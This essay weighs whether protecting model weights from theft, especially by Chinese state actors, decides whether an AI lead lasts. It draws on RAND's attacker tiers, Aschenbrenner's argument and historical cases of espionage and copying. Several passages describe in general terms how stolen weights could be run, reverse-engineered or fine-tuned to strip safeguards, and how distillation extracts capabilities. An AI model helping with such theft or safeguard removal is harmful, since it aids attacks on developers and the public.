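# Does security against model weight theft decide whether an AI lead lasts?

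## What an AI lead consists of and what a thief could take

A company or country leads in AI when its best systems can do more than anyone else's, or when it reaches a given level of ability first. Much of that lead is information, which a spy can copy without taking it away from the owner, who may never notice. This sets AI apart from older sources of national power, such as shipyards and oil fields, and has started an argument about whether any lead can last if the leader cannot keep its secrets from a hostile state. Most of that argument concerns possible Chinese theft from American developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

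### The parts of a lead

The three main inputs to modern AI are compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models), data and algorithms. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, starts from this division. Training turns the inputs into a model, and the people who do it also pick up skills that they never write down. Some of these things would be easier to steal than others.

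The model itself consists of its *weights*, which CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes as billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts and that represent what the model knows. For the largest models they fill terabytes of storage, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, singled them out for study because everything else a developer pays for ends up in them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief who gets the weights avoids that expense. To use the model, the thief then needs only chips to run it and the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together. RAND put the cost of running a model in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), which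 make about 750 words. An attacker might infer the architecture from the weights.

The size of the file helps the defender, because terabytes are hard to move unnoticed. Few employees need to read the raw numbers, so a developer can keep them on a small number of guarded servers and let staff and customers use the model through software that returns only its answers.

*Algorithmic insights* are the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems, such as how to lay out the network, clean the training data, or run a finished model with less compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, close to a threefold gain each year. A thief can copy insights too, often more easily than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, chat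 messages and people's heads. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but according to experts at RAND's workshop, some of the most important ideas are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. There seems to be little relation between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal.

Training data is also easy to copy, but rivals have less reason to steal it. Developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, as RAND points out, so a rival can often collect something similar. But data that a developer commissions for itself, such as people's ratings of a model's answers, has no public equivalent.

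*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people gain from practice and that documents don't fully capture, such as an engineer's sense of why a training run is going wrong. A thief cannot take it by copying files, but a rival can hire the engineer, bribe her or place a colleague beside her. Participants in RAND's workshop ranked human intelligence above every other threat to insights, though each of these routes yields only one person's share of what a team knows. The line between tacit knowledge and algorithmic insight is blurry. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat an expert's mind as one of the places an insight can be held, and several later disagreements are about how much know-how exists only there.

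Compute is physical, so an intruder can't copy it over a network. A rival has to buy, build, rent or smuggle its own, and it needs chips both to run a stolen model and to train the next one.

### Three ways to take a lead from outside

A thief who copies the weights has a working product on the first day and can run the model or retrain it for other purposes without doing any of the original research. An engineer who studies the weights may also work out a few of the methods behind them. But the stolen weights are those of a single model from a single date.

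A thief who learns the insights has no model to deploy at first, but can use them to improve every later model it trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a generative advantage. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make the model more useful and better behaved. A rival who had learned it before its publication could have applied it to one generation of models after another. Using such a method takes enough compute, data and engineering talent, but a thief without them can sell the secret to someone who has them. Insights also lose their value once the field moves past them or another laboratory finds the same thing independently.

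*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. It requires access to the other model's answers but not its weights, so a rival can attempt it as a paying customer through the public interface, and securing the weights does not prevent it. Developers can limit the number of queries from any one set of credentials and block suspicious queries, and RAND recommends both. In 2024 its experts gave even the most capable attackers only a 40 to 60 percent chance of succeeding with distillation. They agreed that the uncertainty was large, and RAND noted that the method could change very rapidly. How much rivals have gained from it since then is disputed.

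None of this applies to an *open-weight model*, one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. There is nothing left to steal.

### The RAND scale of attackers and defences

Whether model weights are secure against theft depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and security staff at AI companies, and sorted attacks into five *operational capacities* (OC1 to OC5) by the resources available to the attackers. It also defined five *security levels* (SL1 to SL5) by which attackers each level should stop.

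| Attackers | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Who this includes | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: can likely thwart them |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: can likely thwart most of them |
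| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Several months | Up to $1 million | Famous criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3: can likely thwart them |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely thwart most of them |
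| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of them |

RAND words the last row more cautiously, saying only that someone could plausibly claim SL5 keeps out a determined great power. The budgets also understate a state's resources because they cover only the specific operation. They leave out the wiretaps, stockpiled software flaws and legal cover that the state built up through decades of earlier spending and can reuse on the next target.

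The step from OC3 to OC4 matters most for state theft. RAND catalogued 38 ways to get closer to a model's weights and estimated how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with each one, in most cases against a technology company with only basic security. Eight of the 38 are probably out of reach for everyone below OC4. For example, a crime syndicate (OC3) has at most a 20 percent chance of placing an agent among a company's job applicants, while an ordinary state operation (OC4) has a 40 to 60 percent chance and a top-priority one more than 80 percent. These figures are averages of expert estimates for one stage of a theft, not measured success rates for whole thefts, and the experts agreed much less about states than about criminals. If the estimates are wrong, they may well be too low, because many of the national security specialists RAND consulted said that the vast majority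 of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

States also differ from criminals in how often they can try. The top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. Whether a leader needs SL4 or SL5 therefore depends partly on whether a rival government would use one of its few top-priority OC5 operations to try to steal an AI model.

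Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later applied the same five classes of attacker to algorithmic insights. Protecting an insight at a given level takes every safeguard that the weights need at that level and more, because insights can leak in many other ways. Even amateurs have a realistic chance of obtaining insights through some of these, such as exposed passwords and former employees.

### Two ways to measure a lead

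The *calendar lead* is the number of months the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The *capability gap* is how much better the leader's systems are at a given moment. The same calendar lead can mean a larger or smaller capability gap, depending on how fast AI is improving.

The same delay leaves a follower further behind when progress is faster. Effective compute is the amount of computation that goes into a model, multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that algorithms contribute about threefold growth a year and training compute about fivefold, so effective compute grows roughly fifteenfold. At that pace, a follower six months behind has about a quarter of the leader's effective compute. If progress were twice as fast, so that a year's growth took six months, the follower would have about a fifteenth. Effective compute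 is only a stand-in for ability, but the gap would widen in the same way for any measure that compounds.

*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* uses a related measure that is easier to pin down, the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Its best guess is that training the second kind of AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first. If effective compute grew fifteenfold a year, that increase would take almost three and a half years. If AI sped up progress tenfold, it would take about four months.

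An outcome is *unipolar* if one actor dominates after advanced AI arrives, and *multipolar* if several actors of comparable power remain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme unipolar case a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination.

A *decisive strategic advantage*, also Bostrom's term, is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. According to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Bostrom reasons that a project gains such an advantage if the gap between it and its rivals grows large enough, and that a faster takeoff makes the gap larger. Leading projects in history have been a few months to a few years ahead of the next, so a takeoff shorter than that could leave the runner-up far behind even if it started only slightly later. Bostrom also lists the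 spread of ideas among the things that affect the gap, and theft is one way for ideas to spread.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that the concept fits AI. In a guest passage in Grace's summary, he argues that new technologies usually spread through the whole world before a small group can use them to dominate. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he finds conceivable but unlikely. A whole country would need a much smaller rise. A RAND report on decisive economic advantage describes a milder way for a lead to become permanent. Better AI leads to wider use, the proceeds go into hardware and more AI, and eventually followers can no longer catch up through policy or competition.

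### The disputed claim

Some argue that a leader who cannot stop a rival state from copying its model weights has no lasting lead, whether AI progress is fast or slow, because the thief starts again from the leader's own level. Others reply that the thief gets the weights but not the people who made them, so a thief who cannot improve the model soon falls behind. Another reply is that if both sides have the same model, the one with more chips runs more copies and trains the successor sooner. A stolen model may also become outdated too quickly to matter, because the leader has replaced it before the thief gets much use out of it. And some think the focus on theft is misplaced, since rivals can also catch up through their own research, published work and distillation.

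## The view that stolen weights end a lead at any takeoff speed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and forceful case that theft ends an AI lead. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that American developers are on course to hand their most valuable work to the Chinese government. He expects them to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields, within a few years and at a cost of trillions of dollars. The result, he argues, will be a large file on a server, and a rival who copies it will have matched the whole effort. He asks readers to imagine Nazi Germany with an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos.

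### Why Aschenbrenner expects states to succeed

He thinks AI researchers underrate espionage because they compare their security with that of other startups. He lists publicly known attacks by states and less capable attackers, who have taken over iPhones knowing only the phone number, infiltrated a nuclear weapons programme whose computers had no link to outside networks, changed Google's source code and copied 22 million security clearance files from the US government.

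Theft by insiders can take much less skill. Linwei Ding, a Google employee, pasted code into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them from Google's network. Aschenbrenner thinks that Google probably has the best security of any AI developer, and that it caught Ding only because Ding then did careless things, such as starting prominent companies in China.

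He thinks all this happened while the Chinese government was not yet taking AGI seriously. Once governments do, he expects every intelligence agency to make AI its first priority. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that even after a private company's crash programme on security, China could probably steal the weights if it made that its top priority. Only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10 percent. Such protection takes years to build, so a developer that started late would have to either finish a system that a rival would promptly copy or wait for the defences and risk losing the lead anyway.

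In 2024, Aschenbrenner was more worried about the theft of algorithmic insights than the theft of weights. He wrote that stealing GPT-4 without OpenAI's training methods would not have helped China much, but that weights would start to matter as models approached AGI. He estimated that American algorithmic secrets could eventually give a rival the equivalent of 10 to 100 times as much compute, and expected China to obtain the key ones within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in 2026.

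Aschenbrenner's main historical example is also about an insight. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons and reluctantly agreed to his colleague Leo Szilard's appeals not to publish the result. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg got the same measurement wrong. The German bomb project had no published figure to check it against and turned from graphite to heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner believes doomed the project. The example shows how valuable a secret measurement can be, but a measurement is knowledge, not a finished product that a thief could use at once.

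### The argument in five steps

Aschenbrenner does not number his premises. The argument about weights needs these:

1. The weights of a frontier model are a file that a thief can copy.
2. At least one capable rival state will try to copy it.
3. The developer's security at the time will not stop that state.
4. The thief has the chips and the skill to run the model and put it to work.
5. So the lead shrinks to the *adaptation time*, the time between the theft and the thief's productive use of the model.

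Suppose a rival is six months behind and needs one month to get a stolen model working. The theft cuts its lag to one month. If effective compute keeps growing fifteenfold a year, the effective compute of the rival's best model rises from about a quarter of the leader's to about four-fifths.

People who hold this view think stolen weights end a lead whether AI progress is slow or fast. If progress is slow, a stolen model stays close to the frontier for a long time. If progress is fast because AI does the research, the thief can use the stolen model to speed up its own work. Either way, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues, the winner of a race to AGI won't have a lead for long, because the loser will just steal the weights. The post's main concern is that better security could give states more reason to race, since easy theft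 makes winning less valuable and losing less frightening.

The fifth step describes the lead on the day the thief gets the model working. The leader keeps improving its models after that, so the gap can widen again. For the lead to stay short, the thief must either steal each new model or improve the stolen one as fast as the leader improves its own. The argument assumes, without stating it, that the thief will do one or the other, and several rival views dispute this.

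Those who think know-how preserves a lead accept that a thief could run the model but deny that it could build the next one, so they expect the gap to reopen. Those who emphasise compute dispute the fourth step, since a thief may have too few chips to make much use of the model. Others accept the first four steps but question the fifth, because a month or two of adaptation could set the thief back a lot if the leader has moved on by then. People who expect rivals to catch up without stealing anything can accept every step, but they doubt that there was a lasting lead for the theft to end.

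The second step, that a rival state will try to steal the weights, looks more likely to hold now than it did a few years ago. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), his testimony to a US commission on relations with China, Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), said that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently. He said American companies are racing to build the most capable systems whatever the cost, while Chinese companies aim for reach, with free models that are good enough for many uses. The Chinese government blocks American AI services and, at the time of his testimony, had bought none of the American chips that Washington had recently cleared for sale. But Lohn thinks the motives are changing, mainly because leading models now give their owners an advantage in cyber operations.

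Aschenbrenner also answers the objection that the United States could move faster in other ways and so stay ahead after a theft. He argues that China may be able to build data centres on a larger scale and may be less cautious about safety, so having equally good models could be enough for it to win. Even if the United States stayed narrowly in front, a lead of one or two months would be worth much less than one of one or two years. With the longer lead, a developer could take an extra six months during the most dangerous period to check that its systems were safe. He adds that Russia, Iran and North Korea could steal the model as well. The point about the shorter lead is persuasive, but it shows that a theft can remove most of the benefit of being ahead, not that it ends the lead.

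### Which theft would matter most

A thief would gain much more from some models than from others. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a list of motives that he describes as hastily written, Dave Banerjee argues that a rival developer would gain little from stealing a model already on sale. A state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to match the original developer's price, so it could not make money by selling access. The weights would reveal the model's architecture but few of the methods used to develop it. A model trained on its developer's internal documents is an exception, because a thief could get trade secrets by asking it questions. Banerjee thinks another government might pay $100 million or more for a stolen model, but he doubts it would if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier.

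Some thieves would still want to steal a released model, because they could remove its safeguards and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. This could do great harm without helping the thieves catch up in AI research.

Stealing an unreleased model could change who leads if the model speeds up AI research. The *research multiplier* is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. Banerjee imagines OpenAI internally using a future GPT-8 with a multiplier of five. A country that stole the model could speed up its own research fivefold, which he thinks would make overtaking the leader much easier. He thinks a model that did not speed up research would be less worth stealing.

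Without the theft, a leader working at five times normal speed would gain four years of ordinary progress on the follower every year. A follower that stole the weights could also work at up to five times normal speed if it had enough compute, and the gap would stop growing so quickly. To overtake the leader, it would still need some further advantage, such as the larger data centres or the lower caution that Aschenbrenner expects of China.

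In Aschenbrenner's worst case, China steals the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI rapidly improves AI. Even if China had been far behind, it could start its own loop, and the American lead would vanish. Both sides would then be under pressure to skip safety precautions.

Banerjee adds that a thief may get only one chance, because the developer would tighten its security after discovering the loss. A patient state therefore has reason to leave today's models alone and wait for one that can do research, so a long period without known thefts is weak evidence that no state is preparing a theft.

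The distinction between released and unreleased models has mattered more since April 2026, when Anthropic offered its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners because of its skill at finding software flaws. Lohn pointed out that outsiders could not try Mythos, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. Daniel Francis (2026), writing in Palladium Magazine, expects developers to withhold more of their best models. He suggests that the US government pay for models whose full abilities only it and its partners would use. He worries about distillation, which rivals can attempt with any public model. Withholding a model closes off that route but leaves theft as one of the few ways to get at its abilities, so stolen weights would be worth more if the government took his advice.

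### The claim in American policy writing

American policy writers have made versions of this argument since 2025, often about the theft of unreleased models. In *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article for The Cipher Brief, Christopher Covino and Oscar Delaney put China seven to ten months behind and argued that the American advantage depends on protecting breakthroughs from theft and sabotage. They also partly answer the doubt about chips, arguing that a thief could use the stolen model to train smaller ones that need less compute, partly avoiding American export controls.

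In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold compared AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities. Helen Toner (2026), CSET's interim executive director and a former member of OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee that AI models are the crown jewels of frontier AI companies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that stolen weights could erase potentially years of technological advantage. Representative Ro Khanna has written to AI companies about the matter.

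These writers have good evidence that rivals want AI secrets and can get some of them. Covino and Delaney cite the security company CrowdStrike, which recorded a 150 percent increase in China-related cyber activity in 2024. Toner lists three thefts. An intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took information about its methods. Ding's theft led in January 2026 to the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. None of these was a theft of weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025.

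Claims that model weights have already been stolen rest on what insiders believe. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Yusuf Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, cites a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which interviewed employees of American developers. Some of them reportedly believed that foreign states regularly steal frontier model weights. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, said on a podcast that he was 90 percent sure Chinese spies were inside both companies. He warned that they could steal models at any time and cancel out any American lead, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. People in these jobs may know things that the public does not, but neither account includes a documented case of theft.

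The claim also has fewer independent sources than people making it. Arnold relies heavily on the same Gladstone report as Mahmood, and Mahmood quotes Aschenbrenner on the lack of background checks. Arnold likens the laboratories' security to Swiss cheese, a comparison that Aschenbrenner had already quoted from the investor Marc Andreessen. Andreessen went on to say that China was downloading all American AI research every night, which he called his own assumption. But the lack of a confirmed theft doesn't show that none has happened, because specialists told RAND that most well-resourced state attacks never become public.

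Lohn says Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the American leaders. If the insiders are right, and China has been stealing frontier weights regularly throughout that time, then theft has not ended the American lead, which is a problem for the argument. Chinese intelligence services may be keeping the models for their own use instead of passing them to companies, or today's weights may help as little as Aschenbrenner thought GPT-4's would. If the thefts have not happened, China got within half a year without them. A decisive theft could still happen later in either case, but neither case shows that weight theft has determined the size of the gap so far.

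Other official accounts emphasize distillation more. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. None of the report's five main findings is about stolen weights, though it also has a classified annex. Mahmood himself gives distillation the largest role, but Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the main cause.

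### Whether security can be the main condition

In *Hot Take*, a short forum post, Peter Jordan compares two extremes. If anyone can steal any model, nobody gains a lasting strategic advantage by training one. If nobody can, the first to reach AGI could dominate everyone else. But the second extreme holds only if rivals also fail to catch up by other means, such as their own research, which weight security does not prevent. The comparison therefore doesn't show that security alone decides whether a lead lasts.

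A condition can be necessary for keeping a lead without deciding how long the lead lasts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what the United States would have to secure to stay ahead: compute, model weights and critical algorithmic secrets. (The paper does not endorse racing for a lead, which it calls highly dangerous.) If losing any one of these would end the lead, all three are necessary, but that is no reason to call weights the main one.

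Some policy writers consider chips more important than weight security. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) estimates that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and disrupting distillation. Anthropic has an interest in which risks governments act on, since rules on weight security would bind it, while chip controls mostly bind others. The Institute for Progress (IFP) includes guidelines against weight theft among more than twenty recommendations, which also cover chip sales and electricity supply.

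The objection is that a lead lasts only as long as the follower's quickest way of catching up takes. Suppose a rival needs one month to adapt a stolen model or, without one, six months to catch up by distillation and its own research. Perfect weight security would lengthen the lead from one month to six. Extending it further would require slowing the other routes, for example with chip controls.

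Aschenbrenner's best reply is that the ways rivals can catch up will change. If the leader withholds an AI that does research five times as fast, rivals can't distil it, and their own research falls further behind every month. Theft would then be by far the quickest way to catch up, and stopping it could preserve a lead of years. This makes security decisive while AI is speeding up research and the best models are not publicly available, but not at every takeoff speed. By the same reasoning, weight security matters much less if progress is slow and the best models are on sale.

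## The view that know-how cannot be stolen with the weights

People who think know-how protects a lead argue that copying a product does not give anyone the ability to make the next one. The history of AI is too short to settle this, so most of the evidence comes from weapons, whose designs spies have stolen for generations.

### What tacit knowledge is

The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist and émigré to Britain, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, Dennis writes that Polanyi had a political motive. He feared that Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union were destroying the freedom of science, and reasoned that if research depended on skills too personal for a state to possess, governments had no business directing it. Sociologists of science, including Harry Collins in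 *Changing Order* (1985), have since used the concept to study how scientists make knowledge and pass it on.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh define explicit knowledge as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols" (*Learning to build the bomb*, Physics Today). Anyone can store it and send it in a letter or a computer file. Tacit knowledge is the rest, which people learn by working next to someone who has it or by long trial and error.

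Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator that Ernest Lawrence invented at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers about it, but other laboratories often could not build a cyclotron without one of his students. Merle Tuve, among the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his would work.

Tacit know-how that protects a lead this year may be built into a standard product a few years later. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method for copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Laboratories now buy a machine to do it.

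### The atomic bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that bomb-making depends heavily on tacit skill. They concluded that if all design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented. A country that wanted them back would have to do something closer to reinventing them than copying them.

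The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected design to be the easy part of building an atomic bomb. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too simple. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

The Soviet Union stole much of what those people wrote down. MacKenzie and Spinardi tell the story in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the Americans were about to test. Soviet designers set out to copy it. They were among the best physicists in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, but it took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans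 had taken to build the original. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) counts 49 months between the first American test and the first Soviet one.

The spies did save the Soviet programme time. The historian David Holloway, who wrote the standard account of the programme, believes that stolen secrets shortened it by months or even years, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director, wrote to a party official that espionage had provided very important guidelines for its research. *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account from MiGFlug, reports that historians put the saving at one to two years, but it is a weak source. If that figure is right, the first Soviet test would otherwise have come 61 to 73 months after the first American one, so theft shortened the American monopoly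 by a fifth to a third.

It is hard to tell how much of the remaining four years was due to missing know-how. The war had devastated the Soviet Union, which also had to build an industry to produce plutonium for the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi name both causes without separating their effects. The British case suggests that construction mattered a great deal. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb and so already had some of the tacit knowledge, but Britain's attempt to copy it also took longer than the Manhattan Project.

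Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is better evidence for the know-how view, but its early failures are evidence about how hard it is to design a new kind of bomb rather than copy an existing one. When the laboratory was founded in 1952, its designers had access to all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos and worked within the same country's nuclear industry. Their first two tests still failed, and one was so weak that it left the tower holding the device standing. As Dennis explains, they were trying to make weapons completely unlike those of Los Alamos, with novel materials and techniques.

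Pakistan had even more help. If news reports are right, China gave it blueprints for a bomb in 1982, along with enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. Dennis thinks this hardly sped up Pakistan's programme, because its engineers still had to learn how to build the bomb. He estimates that the American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War they had only about 50 people that skilled.

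Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but probably does not stop it. MacKenzie and Spinardi add that people willing to take shortcuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

### Stealth fighters

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) makes the fullest modern case that stolen designs are worth less than people fear. Gilli and Gilli accept that countries that were behind could once catch up cheaply by copying, as many people believe they still can. In 1906 Britain launched *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany matched it within three to five years, even though it had little more than a decade of experience in building warships and its navy had ignored intelligence about the new design.

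They think weapons have since become too complex for that. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Three screws sticking out by less than an eighth of an inch make a stealth aircraft easier to detect by radar. An imitator therefore needs what they call *absorptive capacity*, the laboratories, machine tools, test sites and skilled staff required to use foreign knowledge. When a spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them.

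An imitator also needs knowledge that nobody has written down. Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his coauthors wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". In large organisations, this knowledge is spread across so many people that no single defector can bring all of it. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35 fighter, and each could pass on only a fraction of the project's knowledge.

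China is Gilli and Gilli's test case. Hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and obtained about fifty terabytes of data, including blueprints of American stealth fighters. China also got hold of an American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, and it recruited engineers who had worked for Western companies. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, still took about twenty years from the start of the program to entering service in 2017, as long as the F-22. China spent about $22 billion on engines for its combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, but three of the four J-20s that flew at its main air show in 2018 had Russian engines. Gilli and Gilli accept an estimate that a J-20 costs $100 million to $120 million and an F-22 about $143 million. They call that a saving of 14 to 20 percent, although their figures work out at 16 to 30 percent.

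When the US Navy refurbished its nuclear warheads, it could not reproduce Fogbank, a code-named material that the US had made in the 1980s, because the staff who made it had left and few records remained. Reproducing it took about ten years and more than $90 million. This is strong evidence that organisations lose tacit knowledge, but weaker evidence that a lack of it would hold back a rival, since a rival does not have to reproduce the same material to make a working weapon.

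The aircraft evidence has also changed since 2019. In *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, published in January 2026 by the British defence think tank RUSI, Justin Bronk estimates that China had around 50 J-20s in 2020 and was making about 20 a year. By 2025 about 300 had entered service, production had reached some 120 a year, and he calls the upgraded version technologically mature. Gilli and Gilli claimed only that China could not catch up quickly and cheaply by copying, and that still holds. But the obstacles they described delayed China for some years and did not stop it.

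Other analysts give espionage more credit. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) cites an analyst named McInnis, who estimated that Russian help and espionage together had cut China's technology gap with the West from 20 or 30 years to 10 or 15. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), a study by MITRE, an American non-profit that advises the government, attributes most of the Chinese military's present capabilities to its strategy of absorbing foreign technology, but notes that advanced technology is hard to copy.

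Gilli and Gilli themselves explain why a theft may help one country much more than another. In a 2019 Washington Post article, *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?*, they say that stolen data helps most when the thief is "almost there" and has only one or a few problems left to solve.

### The bomber that the Soviet Union copied

The Soviet Union quickly succeeded in copying the American B-29 bomber. Several B-29s landed on Soviet territory during the Second World War, and Stalin told the designer Andrei Tupolev to duplicate the aircraft as fast as he could. Engineers took one apart and, CBS News reports, measured and photographed about 105,000 parts and made 40,000 detailed drawings. Thousands of people at 900 factories and research institutes worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week, knowing that failure could mean exile to Siberia. They had flyable copies within two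 years, and by 1950 the Soviet air force had deployed more than 270, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber*.

The Soviet engineers had two advantages over the bomb designers. They had the finished aircraft to study, whereas Fuchs had supplied only a description of the bomb. They were also close to building such an aircraft themselves, since Tupolev was already working on a comparable bomber, which Stalin made him set aside. Even so, they could not copy everything exactly, because Soviet mills rolled aluminium sheet in metric thicknesses that did not match the American ones.

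According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the project also brought every part of the Soviet aircraft industry, down to the smallest supplier, into the modern age. Soviet engineers learned by making the copy, which counts against the claim that copying a product does not give the copier the ability to make the next one. Gilli and Gilli could answer that aircraft of the 1940s were simple enough to understand by measuring their parts. When the Soviet Union later obtained designs for the supersonic airliner Concorde through espionage, one intelligence analyst judged that Soviet metallurgy was not good enough to use them.

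### Running, fine-tuning and replacing a stolen model

How much know-how a thief needs depends on what it wants to do with the weights.

*Running* the model, or getting it to answer questions, requires knowing its architecture and having software that carries out the calculations in the right order. A forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, considered a thief who has only the weights of an unreleased frontier model. One participant thought the thief could learn a good deal from the file itself. It would at least list the model's tensors (the blocks of numbers that make it up) and their sizes, probably with useful names, and some file formats also include details of the architecture. The thief would still have to work out such things as the activation function, a simple formula that each layer applies to its results. If the developer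 had used a standard one throughout, the thief could try the usual candidates and see which gave the best answers.

Another participant estimated the work at anywhere between "many person-months and millions of person-years", most of it spent reinventing algorithms. The amount would depend on how many new ideas the developer had built into the architecture. For a thousand engineers, the range runs from days to thousands of years. This is one person's guess, and because developers seldom publish the designs of their best models, outsiders can't say where in the range a current model falls. The low end seems more plausible for a rival with a strong laboratory, because its engineers know the published research and have solved similar problems themselves.

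The same participant pointed to Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. People had a paper describing how the model worked and a faulty implementation, but they still needed a fair amount of effort to get Gemma working properly. As with Fuchs's description of the bomb, the written account was not enough, though they did succeed.

Software faults of this kind are easy to miss. Another participant remarked that language models are oddly resilient, so one with a wrong component might still work. It might also be slightly worse than the original without the thief knowing, especially if the model was unreleased and had no published test scores. But a thief can test a guess about the design in minutes or hours by running the model on ordinary text and measuring how well it predicts each next word. A closer match to the original design should give better predictions. By contrast, Chinese engineers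 had to build a new jet engine before they could test it, and one engine blew up on the ground.

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a small set of examples to change what it does, for instance to remove its safeguards. It requires a working copy of the model and suitable examples. The know-how is widespread because researchers and companies worldwide practise on open-weight models. A thief who can run the model can probably fine-tune it too.

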